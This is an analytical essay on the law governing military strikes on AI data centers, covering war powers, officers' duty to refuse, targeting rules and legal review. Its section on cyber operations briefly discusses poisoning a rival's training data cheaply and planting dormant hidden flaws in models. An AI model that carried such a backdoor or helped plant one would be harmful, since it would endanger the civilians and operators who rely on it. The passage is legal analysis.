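An officer ordered to carry out such a strike might also be wrong to think it needed Congress's approval. Presidents of both parties have claimed that they may use force on their own authority as long as the operation falls short of a "war", which only Congress may declare. Within the executive branch, the Office of Legal Counsel decides whether an operation counts as a war. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* traces the office's test to a 1994 opinion on sending troops to Haiti.

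Under this test, government lawyers first ask whether the president could reasonably determine that the operation serves important national interests. They then consider its anticipated "nature, scope and duration". An operation is likely to count as war only if it involves prolonged and substantial fighting, typically with American personnel exposed to significant risk for a substantial period.

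The Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) shows how a short strike can pass legal review. On April 13, 2018, the United States fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. The missiles all landed within a few minutes, and the operation took several hours. The lawyers found that the strikes served important interests in regional stability, in limiting a humanitarian disaster, and in deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons.

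On the second part of the test, they relied on four features of the plan:

- No ground troops took part, and no American aircraft entered Syrian airspace.
- The president had chosen three specific targets, with no open-ended goal such as changing the regime.
- The attack would be over very quickly.
- Escalation seemed unlikely. Planners had picked targets away from Russian forces, used an existing channel with Russia to keep aircraft apart, and timed the missiles for about 4 a.m. to reduce casualties.

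The strike was also small compared with operations that the office had previously found did not amount to war. One was a 2011 air campaign in Libya that used more than 600 missiles and guided munitions, and the others were planned deployments of 20,000 troops each to Haiti and Bosnia.

Its December 2025 opinion on capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, went further. The raid involved ground forces and more than 150 aircraft, and the lawyers expected significant resistance. They nevertheless wrote that even losing the entire strike force would probably not cause enough casualties to make the raid a war under the Constitution, and compared that loss with the 40,934 American casualties they counted in Vietnam. They also treated the UN Charter as not limiting the president's authority under domestic law. An officer who objected that a strike breached the Charter would therefore contradict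 the government's official lawyers.

Scott Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (2026) that the test has narrowed to little more than the danger to American troops. Older opinions considered several factors together, including whether an action was defensive. If danger to Americans is the deciding factor, a president can order nearly any attack from a safe distance, regardless of the harm to people on the ground.

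A missile strike on a few Chinese data centers would resemble the Syrian operation in most respects. The president could cite an interest in preventing a rival from gaining a decisive weapon, the attack could be over in minutes, and no American would need to set foot in China. The difficulty would be the risk of escalation, because the 2018 opinion relied on advice, supported by documents, that Syria and Russia were unlikely to retaliate. It would be hard to say the same of China, which has nuclear weapons, and a careful lawyer could reasonably conclude that the strike needed approval from Congress. But the Office of Legal Counsel works from the facts that officials give it. If they told it that China would probably not retaliate against a limited strike, a favorable opinion would fit its precedents fairly well.

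Outsiders are unlikely to correct a bad legal opinion in time. Courts have never set limits in this area, according to Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, and Congress has tended to resist only after a disaster.

### The 2026 votes on the Iran war

Congress did resist in 2026, although it took almost four months. The House voted 215 to 208 on June 3 to direct the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran. The Senate adopted the same resolution 50 to 48 on June 23, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). Four Republican senators voted for it, one Democrat voted against it, and two Republicans were absent. This was the first time both chambers had passed a measure of this kind under the War Powers Resolution.

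The measure probably does not bind the president, because it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature or veto. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to withdraw troops when Congress directs it this way, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can impose new legal obligations only through a measure presented to the president. Most lawyers think that ruling also invalidates the withdrawal provision. Representative Gregory Meeks, the sponsor, called his resolution binding. A White House official told reporters that it had no force of law and that hostilities had in any case ended with a ceasefire on April 7, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*.

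The White House had also used the ceasefire earlier, in a May 1 letter to Congress, to claim that the 60-day clock had stopped. Writers at Just Security rejected that claim because American military operations were continuing.

The votes may still have some legal effect. Presidents justify unilateral force partly by pointing out that Congress has long gone along with it. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, argues that formal opposition from both chambers undermines that claim and may make judges more willing to hear a challenge. A test of this argument began in September, when another war powers measure failed and the advocacy group NIAC Action sued to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*).

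None of this created a duty for officers to refuse. An order to bomb an Iranian missile site was no more an order to commit a crime on June 24 than on June 22. But a general who doubted the president's authority could now cite a vote of both chambers in support. A general ordered to carry out a one-night strike would not have that support, because the missiles would land before Congress voted.

### Do generals have a heavier duty?

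VanLandingham does expect more of senior officers. They understand the constitutional issues better than a pilot does, they deal directly with civilian leaders, and they face less personal risk if they resist. Because a war takes time to prepare, they can also protest early and retire before the order arrives. She presents this as a professional responsibility with legal roots in Nuremberg, and says that senior American officers would be criminally liable for waging wars that violate international law if the United States had joined the International Criminal Court or made aggression a crime.

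The Nuremberg judgments support her only in part. In 1946 the main tribunal convicted military men of crimes against peace, meaning planning or waging aggressive war. They included Wilhelm Keitel, the head of Hitler's high command, and Admiral Erich Raeder, who the judges found had first conceived the invasion of Norway. Two years later, in the High Command trial, an American tribunal acquitted all 13 of the senior officers it judged of crimes against peace, including field marshals who had commanded army groups and air fleets.

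The judges reasoned that an officer, whatever his rank, was guilty only if he knew that an aggressive war was planned, was in a position to "shape or influence" the policy that brought it about, and used that position to further it. Officers below that level only carried out the policymakers' decisions, even if they commanded hundreds of thousands of men.

The same tribunal convicted 11 of the 13 of war crimes or crimes against humanity. Several had passed on the Commissar Order, which told German troops to kill captured Soviet political officers. The judges held them criminally responsible for relaying that order, but not for the invasion of the Soviet Union itself. They added that a field commander may presume an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal or he knows otherwise, and that he is not criminally liable for misjudging a disputable legal question. A commander ordered to strike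 a data center could probably rely on that presumption if a Justice Department opinion accompanied the order.

The modern crime of aggression is at least as narrow. The member states of the International Criminal Court adopted a definition in 2010, and the court gained jurisdiction over the crime in 2018. The definition covers only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. That standard looks stricter than the one from 1948, because a person can influence a policy without directing it. The act must also be a manifest violation of the UN Charter, and bombing another country's territory can qualify. The court cannot try nationals of non-member countries for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States and China are not members, and either can veto a referral.

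VanLandingham therefore overstates how far criminal liability would reach. A president and a secretary of defense would clearly meet the leadership test. A combatant commander who only carried out their decision probably would not, on the reasoning of the High Command trial. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who commands no forces, could be at greater risk of liability than the commander if he had pressed for the attack. The Nuremberg cases place more responsibility on officers who help make the decision, so these cases support giving honest advice during planning more strongly than they support refusing the final order.

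### Walzer and McMahan on the soldier's guilt

Philosophers disagree about whether the legal position is morally correct. Michael Walzer defended something close to it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. They do not choose the war, they usually believe what their government tells them, and many have little choice about serving. They also lose their ordinary immunity from attack because each side's soldiers threaten the other's. Walzer holds soldiers responsible for how they fight, but blames an unjust war on the leaders who began it. He applies this even to generals, citing Erwin Rommel as an honorable commander in a criminal war.

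Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). A person does not lose his right to life by defending himself against a wrongful attack, even if he wears a uniform. A bank robber cannot plead self-defense after shooting a guard who drew a gun on him. By the same reasoning, soldiers who fight without a just cause wrong the people they kill, even if they attack only military targets. McMahan allows that ignorance and pressure often excuse these soldiers, sometimes almost completely, but an excuse reduces their blame without making the killing right. He does not want courts to punish ordinary soldiers for taking part.

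McMahan's view seems more persuasive for senior officers than for privates. A four-star commander is a volunteer with a legal staff and access to intelligence, and can retire on a pension. Walzer's best reasons for excusing soldiers, that they know little and have little choice, hardly apply to such a commander. Walzer could reply that a general still owes obedience to an elected government, and that civilians would lose control of the military if each general judged whether the country's wars were just.

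McMahan doubts that officers should lean toward obedience when they are unsure, since killing people in an unjust war is generally a worse wrong than declining to fight in a just one. That comparison is less clear for a strike on an AI project, because the president would be claiming that delay risked a catastrophe. If the intelligence for that claim were good, a mistaken refusal could lead to more deaths than a mistaken attack.

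## Would an order to strike an AI data center be unlawful?

The answer depends mainly on what the data center is being used for at the time of the strike and what the officers who receive the order know about it. During a war, a strike on a building that runs the enemy's military AI would usually be lawful. A surprise strike on a company's campus in peacetime would almost certainly be unlawful, but many of the officers involved could not easily tell. The best-documented precedent is a set of Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026, and much of what lawyers wrote about those attacks applies to AI infrastructure in general.

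### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, two scholars of the law of armed conflict, write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that this drone may have narrowly missed the data center, or Iran may have been aiming at something else.

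AWS at first reported only that falling objects had caused sparks and a fire at one of its buildings in the Emirates. By late on March 2, it had confirmed the drone strikes (Fortune, 2026). The company listed structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, along with one in Bahrain. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, standard recovery plans failed because they assume that only one zone will fail at a time. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that banking systems, payment platforms and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*,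 Haranas (2026) reported that AWS announced in September that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had rebuilt elsewhere from backups.

Iran's explanation shifted. State television first reported that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that Iran later claimed the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

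No public information confirms any military use of the Gulf sites, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if American forces used the Gulf sites at all, they more likely ran AI there, close to the fighting, than stored data. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. They suggest Iran may also have wanted to frighten off investors and disrupt daily life.

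Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain again on April 1, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Two days later, a Revolutionary Guard general threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. In July, the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, but W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from AWS.

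American officers may already have carried out a similar order. On March 5, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. Moffet and Travers say in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that there is too little information to judge whether those strikes were lawful.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

Forces may attack a data center only if it is a military objective, and any other object is civilian. To qualify, the data center must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but it accepts the definition as binding.

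A commercial data center is not military by nature, and its location rarely matters, so whether it is a military objective nearly always depends on its use (what it does now) or its purpose (what its owner or the enemy intends it to do later). The bar for an effective contribution to military action is fairly low. A center that stores military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations clearly meets it. Klonowska and Schmitt's example of a center that falls short is one that holds only personnel files for the park rangers of the Army Corps of Engineers.

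The United States reads the first part more broadly than most countries do. It claims that forces may attack objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose exports pay for the fighting. Even on the American view, it would be a stretch for a government lawyer to extend that reasoning to AI companies on the theory that AI makes the whole economy more productive. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to targeting in the Iran war, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Casey Biggerstaff warning that economic resources do not become targets merely by adding to an enemy's overall resources.

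Attackers must also apply the test to each object separately. Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a government cannot declare an entire sector or network a military objective. The same rule applies to a compound of several structures. If one hall on an AI campus serves the army and five others serve ordinary customers, only the first could be a lawful target.

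When in doubt, commanders must presume that an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. The Defense Department added this presumption to its *Law of War Manual* in July 2023, and *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) counts it among the significant changes. Commanders do not need certainty, and how much doubt they may accept depends on the value of the target, the chance that the attack will succeed, and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong. An official who believes that a rival's AI could end in catastrophe will rate the target's value very high, and could use that belief to excuse weak evidence about the building itself.

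Commanders must also establish what a target is before they attack it. Iran first said that it struck the data centers to find out what they did, and an attack for that reason is unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude only that the strikes broke the law if the sites were neither in military use nor almost certain to be. Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. If Jarnecki and Sylvia are right about how little Iran knew, the attacks on the two Emirati sites were probably unlawful whatever was on the servers.

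### How much the civilian part of a shared building counts

Many data centers serve both civilian and military customers. Lawyers often call such a building a dual-use object, but legally it is a military objective if it passes the two-part test. Even then, the rule of proportionality bans excessive civilian harm, and the rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, including choosing another weapon, time or target.

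Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of a data center counts as civilian harm when the military also uses the building. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective if it cannot be divided, so attackers need not weigh the loss of its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that attackers must still weigh that loss, at least where they can identify the civilian parts.

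Suppose the army uses a tenth of the servers in a building, and hospitals, shops and banks use the rest. A missile would probably destroy all the servers, if only through fire. On the American view, the loss of the other servers does not count as civilian harm when judging whether the attack is proportionate. On the Red Cross view it does, and the attacker must also consider narrower methods, such as a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access.

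In practice the two views may be closer than this suggests, because both count harm to people in and around the building and foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients whose hospital loses its records. Neither view counts inconvenience alone. A Dubai resident's loss of access to his bank account counts only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Most of the reported disruption from Iran's strikes therefore carries little legal weight. Even the loss of data that AWS cannot recover may not count, because lawyers disagree about whether data is legally an object.

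Moffet and Travers take a stricter position, arguing that a missile strike on a shared data center risks being indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which disapproves of a broad cyberattack on a shared center when a more focused one is possible. That seems a weak basis for a rule about missiles, since the majority view treats the building as a single target. Their better argument is that the harm could well be disproportionate if a center runs software for a city's water, transport or hospitals.

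### Four possible orders

The table applies these rules to four orders that a president might give. The last column shows whether an ordinary officer would see at once that the order was unlawful.

| Order | Law on resort to force | Law of armed conflict | Obvious to an ordinary officer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Peacetime missile strike on a commercial campus training a frontier model | Almost certainly broken | Probably broken, unless there is reliable evidence of military use | Probably not, if intelligence describes the campus as military |
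| (b) Wartime strike on a data center running military AI | Depends on whether the country had a right to fight | Usually respected, unless civilian harm would be excessive | No, and the order is probably lawful |
| (c) Cyber operation that corrupts a training run without physical damage | Probably not broken, though other rules between states may be | Probably does not apply in peacetime | No |
| (d) Strike timed to kill civilian researchers | Almost certainly broken in peacetime, and probably in wartime too | Broken | Yes, for anyone who knows the reason for the timing |

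### (a) A peacetime strike on a commercial campus

Suppose the United States and China are at peace, and a Chinese company is training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day. The US president orders a missile strike on the data center.

A strike on a Chinese AI data center would almost certainly breach the law on resort to force. China would not consent to it and could veto any Security Council authorization. That leaves self-defense, which requires an armed attack that is under way or imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to meet that standard. Their conclusion deserves some weight because they are otherwise fairly open to sabotage of Chinese AI. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a nuclear weapon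 that Iraq might later have built, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

As the previous section explained, this kind of illegality probably creates no duty to refuse. Whether the campus is a military objective is a separate question that an officer would have to consider. If the company is training a commercial product there, the campus has no present military use, and the government would have to argue that its purpose is military.

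Schmitt accepts that an attacker may strike a building before the enemy puts it to military use. But he writes that the attacker must have evidence of intended military use reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that it will happen. Worst-case assumptions are not enough, and neither is the mere possibility of converting the building.

Ronald Alcala, an Army colonel, and Hitoshi Nasu, who both teach law at West Point, take a more permissive view in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), writing that data centers may qualify as military objectives before any armed force uses them. In their view, a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intentions, and computers with exceptional processing power, such as El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, might qualify because of what they could do. In support,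 they argue that states have long treated oil refineries and similar infrastructure as legitimate targets because of their military potential.

Schmitt's reading seems more persuasive for an AI campus. An army at war needs fuel, so it is fairly safe to infer that a refinery will supply it. A large computer can be used for almost anything, and if capability alone were enough to make it a target, an enemy could lawfully bomb most of the big data centers in the United States. Still, a commander whose lawyers favored the strike could cite a serving American colonel, which makes it harder to call the order patently unlawful.

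### Can stopping an unfinished model offer a definite advantage?

Even Alcala and Nasu require a definite military advantage, which is the hardest part of the test to satisfy with a model that does not yet exist. Under the *Law of War Manual*, a definite advantage must be concrete and perceptible, not "merely hypothetical or speculative", but it need not be immediate. The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 treaty rules out attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages.

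The best argument for the strike is that the campus is like a tank factory still under construction. Nobody thinks an army at war must wait for the first tank to leave the factory. The factory's purpose is military, and destroying it offers a definite advantage even though no tanks exist yet.

The comparison fails because everyone knows what a tank factory will produce and who will use it. For the strike on the campus to bring a military advantage, several uncertain things must all be true:

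- The training run would have produced a model with the ability the president fears.
- China's armed forces would have obtained the model and put it to use.
- They would have done so in time to affect a conflict with the United States.
- Destroying this campus would stop them, and the company could not simply finish the work elsewhere.

If officials were 80 percent confident of each step, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be about 41 percent. The law sets no numerical threshold, and the 80 percent figure is invented, but it is probably too high for the first step, because developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. The fourth step is also doubtful. Alcala and Nasu themselves write that even very valuable computers may not qualify as military objectives when the enemy has several alternatives.

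A speculative advantage does not make a target a military objective, however large the advantage would be. Its size matters only at the next stage, when commanders weigh it against civilian harm. A supporter of the strike could answer that a 41 percent chance of preventing a decisive defeat might be worth far more than the certain destruction of an ammunition depot. This is a reasonable way to make policy, but it does not fit the structure of the law very well. The advantage must also be military. Keeping a rival from becoming richer or more influential does not count, nor does pressing it to accept an agreement.

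The case for the strike would be much stronger if China's armed forces already relied on an earlier version of the model. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran. Claude had been built partly at Amazon's 500,000-chip data center in Indiana. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, whether that made the site comparable to a bomb factory. He said it depended on what the site was doing when it was attacked. It could be a target if it was still training a model that the military used in operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that past training is not enough to make a data center a target.

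The law permits an attack most clearly at about the point when strategists who want to stop a rival's AI project would consider it too late. Before the model exists, its military value is mostly speculation. Once training ends and the rival's armed forces start to use the model, the evidence of its military value is good, but the lawful target is now the data center that runs it, and copies may be running in many places.

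A combatant commander who received order (a) would know that the two countries were at peace, but would probably not know enough about the campus to judge whether it was a military target. The order would presumably come with an intelligence assessment that China's military intended to use the model, and perhaps a Justice Department opinion. The strike would be obviously illegal only if it was clear from the order that the campus had no military connection, because deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime.

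### (b) A wartime strike on a data center running military AI

Suppose the United States and China are already at war, and China's forces use a data center to select targets. Whether the United States has a right to fight depends on how the war began, but the data center plainly contributes to military action. Destroying it would interrupt China's operations, and the advantage could be considerable if the center supplies scarce chips for running or updating military AI.

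An attacker may gain very little from striking a data center if backup copies let the enemy move the same work to another site within minutes. Alcala and Nasu think the site might then not be a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt think the military advantage would still be definite but would justify less civilian harm. UNIDIR's analysts write that the assessment must ignore backups. Klonowska and Schmitt's rule would be the most workable for commanders, because it would let them strike such sites under tighter limits on civilian losses.

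A data center can also quickly lose its status as a military objective. Cloud companies move work between sites and do not publish where each customer's data is, so last week's intelligence may describe a building that now serves only civilians. The work may even have moved to a neutral country, and a strike there would need its own justification under the law on resort to force.

Planners might prefer to attack the data center's power supply. A substation that serves only the data center could be a good choice, because disabling it might spare the building and everyone in it. Attacking a power plant that also supplies a city is legally riskier, because a power cut can shut down hospitals and water pumps. The *Expert Q&A* treats such effects as foreseeable harm that commanders must weigh before attacking.

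A president might also describe the strike as retaliation for an attack on American data centers. If the strike would otherwise be illegal, the law calls it a reprisal and allows it only to make an enemy stop violating the law of armed conflict. The victim must first exhaust other means, demand that the enemy stop and give a warning, and very senior officials must approve. Many countries have renounced reprisals against civilian objects, but the United States disputes that customary law bans them. An order to retaliate against a civilian data center would probably be illegal because the conditions are so strict, but an officer could not safely assume that it was.

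Most orders of type (b) would be lawful. The most likely exception is an order for a strike that would foreseeably kill many civilians for a small military gain. An officer would need good estimates of both the deaths and the gain to recognize that such an order is unlawful.

### (c) A cyber operation that corrupts a training run

An intelligence agency or cyber unit might instead secretly alter the data used to train a rival's model so that the model works badly. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60.

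Such an operation would probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. Corn and Jensen write that it might still break the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs, depending on what the attacker means to achieve. Secretly slowing a project down may not be coercive, but sabotaging it to force the rival government to abandon its AI program looks much more coercive. Some supporters of deterrence by sabotage favor something close to this.

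States also disagree about whether an intrusion that damages nothing violates sovereignty. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorized access to a country's computer systems is unlawful. Japan and most Western governments say a violation requires physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with inherently governmental work. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position. Kurosaki points out that avoiding a position gives American agencies more freedom to operate abroad but leaves the country without a clear legal complaint when someone corrupts American models.

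The law of armed conflict probably does not apply to such an operation in peacetime. Even in wartime, most of its targeting rules cover only operations likely to kill, injure or destroy. The analysis would change if the saboteurs planted a hidden flaw in a model that they expected to run a hospital or a power grid. Such a flaw can stay dormant until something triggers it, so the saboteurs would be planning a long-delayed attack on civilians.

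Ordinary corruption of a training run is probably not a crime, and an officer would not see it as one. A breach of sovereignty is a wrong by one state against another, and the officer who carried it out would not normally be committing a crime under American law. Few officers could work out which view of sovereignty is correct, since governments have not agreed on one.

### (d) A strike timed to kill researchers

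Destroying a campus does not destroy its researchers' knowledge, so a government determined to end a project might order a missile strike during working hours to kill the researchers as well.

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues explain that, for the Red Cross, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, kill or injure protected people, or damage protected property. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other. Working in a weapons factory does not meet the test because its link to any particular harm is too remote, and the link is even more remote for a scientist training a general-purpose model.

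Hickey and colleagues warn, however, that an enemy might claim the right to attack employees who conduct offensive cyber operations or refine the AI that selects military targets. Someone operating such a system during a battle may well be taking a direct part in hostilities. A researcher who is a member of the armed forces is a lawful target in wartime, even at a desk. None of these cases makes a company's civilian staff as a group lawful targets.

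Order (d) would be unlawful even if the building were a legitimate target, because it makes the civilians inside a target. Planners attacking such a building must instead consider striking when fewer civilians will be present. Schmitt gives the example of two Russian warehouses that Ukrainian drones hit in July 2026, killing eight employees. If the warehouses supplied parts for military drones, he writes, the presence of a night shift did not make them immune, and Ukraine may have chosen the early morning because fewer people would be there. Order (d) could also break the law on resort to force, even in an otherwise lawful war, because attacking something other than a military objective can exceed the limits of self-defense, as the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* explains.

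Of the four orders, an American officer would most clearly have to refuse this one, because an order to kill civilians for what they know is close to the textbook examples of a crime. Some officers might still hesitate, since governments have killed weapons scientists before, as Israel openly did in Iran in June 2025.

Whether an officer recognizes that order (d) is unlawful depends on how much of the plan he sees. The staff who set the time of the attack would have to know why the president wanted 2 p.m. instead of 2 a.m., but the crew that launched the missiles might not be able to tell the order from a lawful strike on the same building.

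## How do military lawyers review a strike before it is ordered?

Lawyers review a planned strike at every level, from the headquarters that proposes the target up to the Justice Department. They have no command authority, so the decision stays with a commander, the secretary of defense or the president. Their advice can still change the outcome because they give it while planners are choosing among options, before any officer has an order to obey or refuse.

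### From a target nomination to the president's decision

Suppose the secretary of defense asks Indo-Pacific Command for options against a Chinese AI data center. Analysts at the command would nominate the building as a target and put what they know about it in an electronic target folder, following the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standards for target development. Other intelligence analysts would then vet the folder by checking whether the building is what the command thinks it is.

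Next, the command's staff validate the target. Lawyers help assess whether the building is a military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the commander's instructions on when and how to use force. According to Just Security's guide to targeting in the Iran war, validation means only that forces could lawfully attack the target based on the available intelligence, and does not authorize them to do so.

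Commands also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, and a restricted list of lawful targets that need extra scrutiny or a more senior officer's approval. A data center in China would surely need a senior officer's approval, because striking it would have strategic consequences. A separate procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review appears in a list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017), but its contents are not public.

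Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm. They look at what lies within reach of the blast and consider other warheads, fuzes and angles of attack to reduce the damage. If people would still be at risk, the planners estimate deaths from the number likely to be there by day or at night. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision. This method deals mainly with blast and fragments. For a data center, someone would have to work out separately how losing the servers would affect the hospitals and water systems that depend on them.

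The combatant commander's senior lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the resulting plan. This lawyer's office has usually seen the option before, because military doctrine has legal advisers take part in planning from the first intelligence work through execution (quoted in FAS's *Joint Chiefs on Legal Support to Military Operations*). *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the relationship between judge advocates (JAGs) and commanders as "JAGs advise; commanders decide." A commander can approve a strike against the lawyer's advice, and is accountable for it whatever the advice was.

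In Washington, a one-star officer serves as legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and reviews what the chairman will recommend. The Pentagon's general counsel, a civilian appointed by the president, advises the secretary of defense. For a strike on another country, the White House would probably also ask the Office of Legal Counsel whether the president may order it without Congress.

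| Stage | Who can stop the option | Who can only advise | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination and vetting | The commander and, in practice, analysts who reject the intelligence | Lawyers, if anyone consults them this early | Electronic target folder |
| Validation and harm estimate | The commander, or a more senior one if expected harm is high | Judge advocates and targeting staff | Target lists and the estimate |
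| Combatant command | The combatant commander, by leaving it out of the options, though the secretary can ask for it anyway | Staff judge advocate | Legal review, written or oral |
| Joint Staff | Nobody | The chairman and the chairman's legal counsel | Classified memos, if anyone writes them |
| Secretary's office | The secretary, unless the president insists | The Pentagon's general counsel | Classified memos, if anyone writes them |
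| White House | The president | Office of Legal Counsel, though officials seldom defy it | Opinion, often secret and sometimes finished after the strike |

The review can be much less extensive than the one in the table. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, four government lawyers, including the Pentagon's general counsel and the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did the high-level legal work in secret. They wrote five memos, and the attorney general learned of the raid only the day before. The Office of Legal Counsel cleared the 2018 missile strikes on Syria in advance but did not finish its written opinion until about seven weeks after the strikes.

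Planners usually have hours or days to prepare a strike on a fixed target, and Just Security notes that the same legal standards apply when they have far less time. A data center cannot move, so there should be time for a full review, but a president who believed that a rival's AI was days from a breakthrough might not allow that time.

### Why review may change more decisions than refusal

Commanders drop or alter many strike options before anyone gives an order that an officer could refuse. A lawyer who doubts that an option is lawful can ask for better intelligence, a smaller weapon or a different time. The commander can agree without confronting anyone, and the president may never learn of the original option.

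In the peacetime strike on a commercial AI campus, the command's lawyers might find evidence of military work in only one of six halls, and planners could then remove the other five from the plan. They could also move the attack from 2 p.m. to 2 a.m. or propose a cyber operation instead. If there were no good evidence of military use, the commander could report that the staff could not validate the target. The secretary would then have to overrule that finding openly or choose another option.

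Lawyers at headquarters also know things that the people launching the missiles do not, such as why the president wants the attack at a particular hour.

It is hard to know how often review has this effect, because most of the records are classified and nobody publishes a count of abandoned strikes. The 2018 Syria strikes are some indirect evidence that it does, since the planners' cautious choice of targets and timing helped the operation pass the Office of Legal Counsel's test. There is no public information on whether lawyers had asked for those choices.

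Legal review is a weaker check on mistakes. Lawyers ask whether a commander could reasonably rely on the intelligence, and they cannot independently verify whether China is about to build a dangerous model. They would probably approve a lawful strike based on a wrong but well-supported estimate.

### The statutes on independent advice

Section 7037 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with the Army judge advocate general's ability to give independent legal advice to the secretary of the Army or the Army's chief of staff. It gives the same protection to Army lawyers who advise the commanders of military units. Congress passed parallel provisions for the other services and for the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A board of officers must also recommend candidates for judge advocate general, which limits the secretary's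 freedom to choose.

Congress added the ban for the Army in October 2004. The same law removed a sentence that had let the president end a judge advocate general's appointment at any time, leaving only the four-year term. A dismissed judge advocate general could argue that the president can no longer end the term early, but that argument is probably weak. A former Navy lawyer accepts in Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* that military officers serve at the president's discretion.

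The same writer recalls that the George W. Bush administration wanted approval for harsh interrogation. Civilian officials knew the senior uniformed lawyers objected, so they left them out of the group that produced what became known as the torture memos. In response, Congress raised the top military lawyers from two stars to three in 2008. It dropped the Army's three-star requirement from the statute in 2016.

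That episode also shows a weakness in the statutes, which protect a lawyer who gives advice but do not require the president or the secretary to ask for it. The ban on interference applies only to people in the Defense Department, so the Justice Department can reach the opposite conclusion and prevail without violating the ban. Section 7037 itself contains no penalty for interference.

### The dismissals of February 2025

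On February 21, 2025, the day President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) reports three dismissals, while Just Security's *Cuba Libre*, written by retired judge advocates, mentions only the Army and Air Force dismissals.

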